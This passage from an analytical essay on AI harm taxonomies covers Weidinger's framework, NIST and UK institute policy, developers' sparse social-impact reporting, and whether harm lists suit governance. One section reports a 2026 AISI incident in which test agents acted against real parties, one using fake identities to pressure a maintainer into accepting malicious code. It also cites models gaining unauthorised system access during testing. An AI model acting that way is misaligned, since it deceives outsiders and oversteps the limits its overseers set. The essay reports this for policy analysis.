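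NIST's ARIA programme comes closer to the three layers, because it combines model testing and red teaming with field testing of how people use the model. The match is still loose. Model testing and most red teaming would both sit at the capability layer, field testing mainly concerns human interaction, and none of them is designed around effects on a whole society. Weidinger and colleagues mention the ARIA pilot as an early publicly funded effort, so they knew of NIST's work. Neither that mention nor the supporting citation in the generative AI profile is evidence that NIST took the design from them. NIST's 2026 guidance covers benchmark evaluation, which the framework places at the capability layer, so the subject alone gives no reason to infer Weidinger's influence.

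The British government's introduction to its AI Safety Institute referred to the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand and govern advanced AI, in a passage that Data & Society quotes. The institute has also worked on societal impacts and on AI's influence over people, which are subjects for the outer layers of the 2023 framework, but other researchers had been asking for such work for years. Geoffrey Irving, one of the taxonomy's twenty-three authors, went on to work at the institute, linking it to Weidinger's team. He did not co-write the 2023 paper, however, and his move does not show that the institute adopted its framework.

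Early in 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) quotes its announcement that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, especially those to national security. This excludes much of the taxonomy's first area, discrimination, even if the institute works on human influence.

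### The Consortium

The US AI Safety Institute is a better case for judging how sociotechnical researchers fared, because some of them tried to shape it from the start. NIST, which housed the institute, gathered more than 280 organisations from industry, universities and civil society into a consortium to help develop guidelines for measuring AI. Serena Oduro led Data & Society's involvement.

At the first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Oduro asked that every working group address civil society's concerns, because bias affects model evaluation, red teaming and synthetic content alike. By her account, NIST did not take up the request and turned the Society and Technology group into one on "Safety & Security".

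In February 2024 Data & Society sent NIST a formal comment on the agency's duties under President Biden's executive order, *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024). The following month it joined the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and other groups in a letter to the commerce secretary, arguing that work on the theoretical risks of AI should begin with the harms AI was already causing. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes the letter. In September, ten months after the first workshop, the Institute for Advanced Study's readout of a meeting with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), still included a recommendation that frameworks for evaluating models contain sociotechnical perspectives.

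In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to focus on security and American competitiveness and serve as industry's main point of contact. Oduro concluded that the government was no longer interested in collaborating on AI safety, though the consortium still existed at that point.

Oduro and three co-authors, including Erie Meyer, used the consortium as one of two case studies in *Troubling translation* (2025). They criticise the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings for policymakers. They argue that simpler language is not enough, because influence depends on relationships and on knowing how to work in settings where academics, officials and practitioners have unequal standing. The study is partly a participant's account, and an official might explain the change of working group differently.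 Still, the sequence of events supports its main point. The people at NIST had heard the sociotechnical argument since the first meeting, so a clearer explanation or a better framework from Weidinger would probably not have saved the group.

### What developers report

The largest recent count gives little sign that companies are voluntarily moving towards sociotechnical evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outsiders. It scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and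 3 enough detail to understand the result properly.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap probably comes from the sampling. The researchers searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias entered the sample because it tested bias, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it ignored. The developers' average is informative even without the comparison, because it is below the score for a vague mention.

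Google had the highest average among the sixteen developers in one table of selected results, at 1.30, ahead of Meta at 1.18, OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. The study offers no evidence about why Google reports more, so the result can't be credited to Weidinger's team on this basis. It also found that reporting by Google, Meta and Anthropic had become less detailed over time. Across all developers, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias also declined, but unevenly, with an average score of 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

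Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. A third explanation was that companies often run tests only when doing so helps sell a product, affects business results or satisfies a regulator. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but the motives fit the environmental figures well, since companies that had once published such figures clearly knew how to produce them.

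Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps by testing for bias or harmful content, but they need information from the developer to work out a model's energy use or labour conditions. This is the weak point in the 2023 division of labour, which makes outsiders mainly responsible for evaluating systemic impact.

Reuel's team cited Weidinger's 2023 paper but preferred a taxonomy by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, calling Weidinger's "too narrowly scoped to only model behaviors". That is a strange description, since the purpose of Weidinger's framework is to look beyond the model. The team then counted only properties of the model and its development, leaving out effects on people and society because these depend on how someone deploys the model. They also excluded joint reports with bodies such as the UK institute, which dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. Their figures therefore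 cannot update the 9.1% and 5.3% of 2023, and the share of testing that involves users or society could have risen or fallen since then.

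## Is a list of harms a sound basis for governing AI?

A government or company that used a list of harms to decide what to test, restrict or report would rely on four premises: that people can list the important harms in advance, that testers can turn the categories into tests that track real harm, that the list directs attention well, and that it does not favour its authors. Weidinger and colleagues did not present their taxonomy as a plan for regulation. Most critics whose arguments bear on these premises write about taxonomies or AI testing in general rather than about Weidinger's work.

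### Listing harms in advance

The best argument that people can foresee the important harms is that Weidinger's team finished its taxonomy before ChatGPT existed, and the team behind the MIT repository later kept all six of its areas. But the MIT team also had to add a seventh, for failures of AI systems themselves, and a recent incident shows why they needed it.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's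 Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge could not be solved within its rules, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The institute warns that these were few events under unusual conditions, and that it cannot yet tell to what extent the model treated the situation as fictional. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing.

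The attack on the software project does not fit clearly into any of the six risk areas. Weidinger's team defined malicious use by the user's intention, and AISI's testers did not intend to harm the project, though the attack resembles malicious use and the 2021 report has an entry on code for cyberattacks. Human-computer interaction harms include manipulation, but only of people who use the system, and the maintainer was not using the agent. Such agents are outside the taxonomy's stated scope, but a regulator relying on it in 2026 would have no category for questions to developers about agents that exceed their instructions.

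*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) did anticipate this kind of incident. It named deception and cyber-offence among the capabilities to watch, and warned that AI systems might apply such capabilities harmfully without anyone misusing them. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against this particular list than against using lists of harms.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) criticise audits in general for examining a model, or one part of a product, in isolation. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. A moment of stress leads to a formal report, even if no single part malfunctioned.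 Agents make such chains harder to examine because they may choose their tools while they work, so nobody can map the whole chain beforehand. A taxonomy could anticipate this outcome, a misleading report about someone's health, but listing it would not tell an auditor where to look for the cause.

Defenders of lists can reply that lists can be updated. Weidinger and colleagues called theirs "an evolving framework" and expected others to add to it. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, quote a United Nations advisory body that considered a list of AI risks "for all time" a "fool's errand". Abercrombie and colleagues planned to keep updating their own list, but the work had already taken hundreds of hours, and they doubted volunteers could keep doing it.

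A list also tends to be revised after the first case of a new harm, and one written into law takes longer to amend than one on a web page. General precautions are more useful against harms nobody has listed yet. AISI concluded that testers should assume a capable model may act beyond its remit and should limit in advance what it can access. Similarly, the maintainer who rejected the malicious code didn't need a category for it.

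### From a category to a test

In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues criticise Weidinger's and Renee Shelby's taxonomies by name, calling such taxonomies "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape but too broad for individual risk assessments". They argue that harm depends on context. False information may be dangerous in an answer about politics but harmless in a short story.

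"Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards" instead proposes a card for each risk. The card describes the risk, gives evidence that it can cause harm, states who could be harmed and under what conditions, and includes a sample prompt with the harmful output. A card for incorrect painkiller doses would name the patient as the person at risk and note that someone has to take the dose without checking it. The makers of a pharmacy chatbot would need this card, but the makers of a poetry app could probably leave it out.

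Each Risk Card also places its risk in existing taxonomies, and Derczynski and colleagues reproduce Weidinger's categories, with code numbers, for this purpose. The wrong dose would get two numbers, one for material harm from poor information and one for overreliance. Derczynski and colleagues thus reused the taxonomy's structure, although they thought the taxonomy insufficient on its own.

Weidinger's own colleagues saw the difficulty early. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, with Weidinger among the co-authors, acknowledged that it is not straightforward to turn foresight about harms into rigorous benchmarks. Wallach and colleagues explain why, using measurement theory from the social sciences. They separate four levels:

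1. the background concept, meaning everything people understand by a word such as "demeaning";
2. the systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things one can observe;
3. the measurement instruments, such as instructions for the people who label a model's outputs;
4. the measurements themselves.

To measure demeaning text, testers would choose which social groups to cover and then which signs to count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They would then write the labelling instructions. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measurement tool, so that nobody knows exactly what a score measures. They cite StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes, which left paid labellers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

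This criticism is aimed at the whole field, and Wallach's team cites Weidinger's 2023 paper to support the view that generative AI is hard to measure. It also affects the taxonomy, because in 2022 Weidinger and colleagues used StereoSet results as part of their evidence that language models reproduce stereotypes. They had other evidence, so the risk keeps its "observed" label, but StereoSet supports it less firmly than a reader might assume.

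A category in a taxonomy is close to a background concept, and anyone who wants to test for it still has most of the work to do. To define even a wrong painkiller dose, testers would have to decide, for instance, whether a dose is wrong if it is safe for most adults but dangerous for someone with liver disease. Wallach and colleagues add that testers must check a test's validity again in each new context. A dosing test that works for questions from nurses may work poorly for questions from worried parents.

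Some researchers have turned risk categories into tests. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a safety benchmark built on 314 risk categories from laws and company policies. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that almost all of the 74 or more existing taxonomies list risks without providing a way to test for them. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and they use leaks of personal information as an example of how to get from naming a risk to grading it.

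The test they use places email addresses in the text given to a model and counts how often the model reveals them. An early version of GPT-4 revealed none when the testers gave it no example of a disclosure. It revealed them in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity score from 0 to 5, which gives 1, 4 and 5 for these results. It bases the grade on the worst score, so the grade is E, the lowest. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden how quickly the model stopped refusing as testers added examples.

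The thresholds involve judgement as well as arithmetic. A leak of information that the user supplied reaches the top severity at a rate of 60%, but a leak of personal data that the model memorised in training reaches it at 30%, because the user has no way of knowing about the exposure.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues took the leak rates from a published benchmark and call their thresholds a first calibration. They disclose the thresholds for this example but keep most others within the company, so outsiders cannot check how Eticas would grade most risks. The example shows that testers can turn a category into a repeatable test, but it does not establish that the grade tracks real harm, because a leak rate measures how often the model leaks information without counting the people harmed.

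### Directing attention

A common list can show that two differently worded rules concern the same problem. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws the 314 categories from eight government policies and sixteen policies from nine AI companies. OpenAI prohibited tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of medicine with its Gemma models. The taxonomy puts both rules under advice in heavily regulated industries. A regulator asking who is responsible for the painkiller dose would want to know that the two rules are related.

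Weidinger's categories have also served as a common vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, two fields that compete for money and attention. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% of the papers fell into the group that did not. To compare the risks the fields discuss, the study sorted the papers into categories adapted partly from Weidinger's 2021 report. Kasirzadeh co-wrote that report, so the study is weak evidence that the categories spread, but it shows how a shared list can be used to compare the concerns of two fields that rarely engage with each other.

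Shared names do not settle what to deal with first. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that a model for managing risk needs both the likelihood of an incident and the harm to expect from it. In the simplest version, with *p* for the probability of an event and *s* for the number of people it would harm,

expected harm = p × s

Weidinger's taxonomy separates observed from anticipated risks but doesn't estimate how likely each one is or how many people it would harm. Suppose one failure has a 90% chance of harming 100 people this year, and another has a 0.1% chance of harming a million. The expected harm is 90 people in the first case and 1,000 in the second, yet each failure takes up one line in a list. Derczynski and colleagues treat risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, so in their terms the taxonomy lists hazards and harms rather than risks.

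Shevlane and colleagues start with severity, considering only "extreme" risks, such as those that could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They then ask whether a model has capabilities that could cause such harm, and whether it is inclined to use them that way. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm were it misused or misaligned. They say developers should delay training or hold back a release if test results are worrying. The frontier safety frameworks that companies later published have a similar design.

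This gives a developer clear priorities, but only by leaving a great deal out. Shevlane and colleagues exclude harms that depend especially on wider social and economic forces, and harms from models that do important tasks badly, which would include the wrong painkiller dose. They consider both kinds important and expect existing tests of accuracy to deal with incompetence. Their method doesn't give a probability either, because they assume the misuse or misalignment and ask what could follow. It also relies on its own list of nine dangerous capabilities, which they describe as incomplete.

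Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins co-wrote both this paper and Weidinger's taxonomy, so they apparently saw no conflict in working on both. The two approaches are compatible if harms are listed first and ranked afterwards. European lawmakers did something like this in the AI Act. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* counts 23 of its broader risk categories in the Act's non-binding recitals and seven in the mandatory requirements. Eticas likewise names the risk first and then adds its severity.

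Listing harms first and setting priorities later is a good answer as long as someone follows through on the second step. If an organisation stops at the list, the harms that are easiest to test may become its priorities by default. Abercrombie and colleagues also warn that putting an event into a general category can make it seem less serious than it was for the people it affected.

### Who draws up the list

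*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that finds racial bias in its software for screening job applicants. Civil society groups would probably see a violation of rights, while the company might worry more about its reputation. If what counts as a risk depends on who assesses it, a list written by AI developers could unintentionally leave out risks that matter to others.

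There is reason to suspect that Weidinger's taxonomy reflects the interests of the company that produced it. DeepMind researchers held the workshops behind it, and it originally left out most harms that arise while companies build their models, such as poor working conditions for data labellers. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and identified 14 categories of harm to individuals, society and the biosphere. Their main concerns included the extraction of labour and natural resources.

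They object, however, to the attention that the British AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process gave to speculative catastrophes, not to Weidinger's work. They used her 2022 paper as one of eight starting points for their own review. Abercrombie and colleagues include the paper in a table of existing taxonomies and say that such taxonomies "tend to reflect the goals and biases of their creators".

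Another table in the same paper compares how well several lists, not including Weidinger's, cover nine types of harm. The table shows gaps in both company and public lists. Microsoft's has no entry for harm to autonomy, reputation, finances, or society and culture. One by Sony researchers, which deals with speech generators, has none for human rights or the environment. The list from the OECD, an organisation of governments, leaves out autonomy, finances and the environment.

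Abercrombie's group tried to avoid the problem by relying on volunteers, taking no money from companies or governments, and starting from more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues. Those records come largely from media, legal and research reports, so unreported harms are likely to be missing. The group also chose to concentrate on near-term harms, so its taxonomy still reflects its creators' goals.

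*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* derives its categories from laws and company policies, and so replaces the researchers' preferences with those of governments and companies. The paper notes that some of the "risks" Chinese regulators require companies to avoid, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. Company policies have a different bias. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned worse job quality, surveillance of workers and disruption of the labour market, but none of the company policies in the sample covered these harms. One likely reason is that they were acceptable use policies, which restrict what customers may do and largely leave out the effects of the company's own business.

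In 2021, Weidinger's team listed inequality, worse job quality and environmental harm from running the models. A list designed to protect DeepMind would probably have left these out. The team drew on several disciplines and on reports from civil society, and it published its reasons and sources for each entry. Although this openness does not remove bias, it let outsiders see what was missing and add it.

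### What survives of the four premises

People can list many important harms in advance, but the agent incident shows that regulators also need precautions that work for harms not on the list. The premise about testing holds only where someone has defined the harm category for a particular use and checked that the test result is meaningful for that use. A list helps people avoid overlooking harms, but it is a poor guide to which ones should come first. Every list reflects its authors' interests, although Weidinger's shows fewer signs of commercial bias than the company policies do.

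A legislator could use the taxonomy to look for gaps in a draft law. To decide which duties to impose, and at what threshold, they would need evidence from elsewhere about how likely and severe each harm is.
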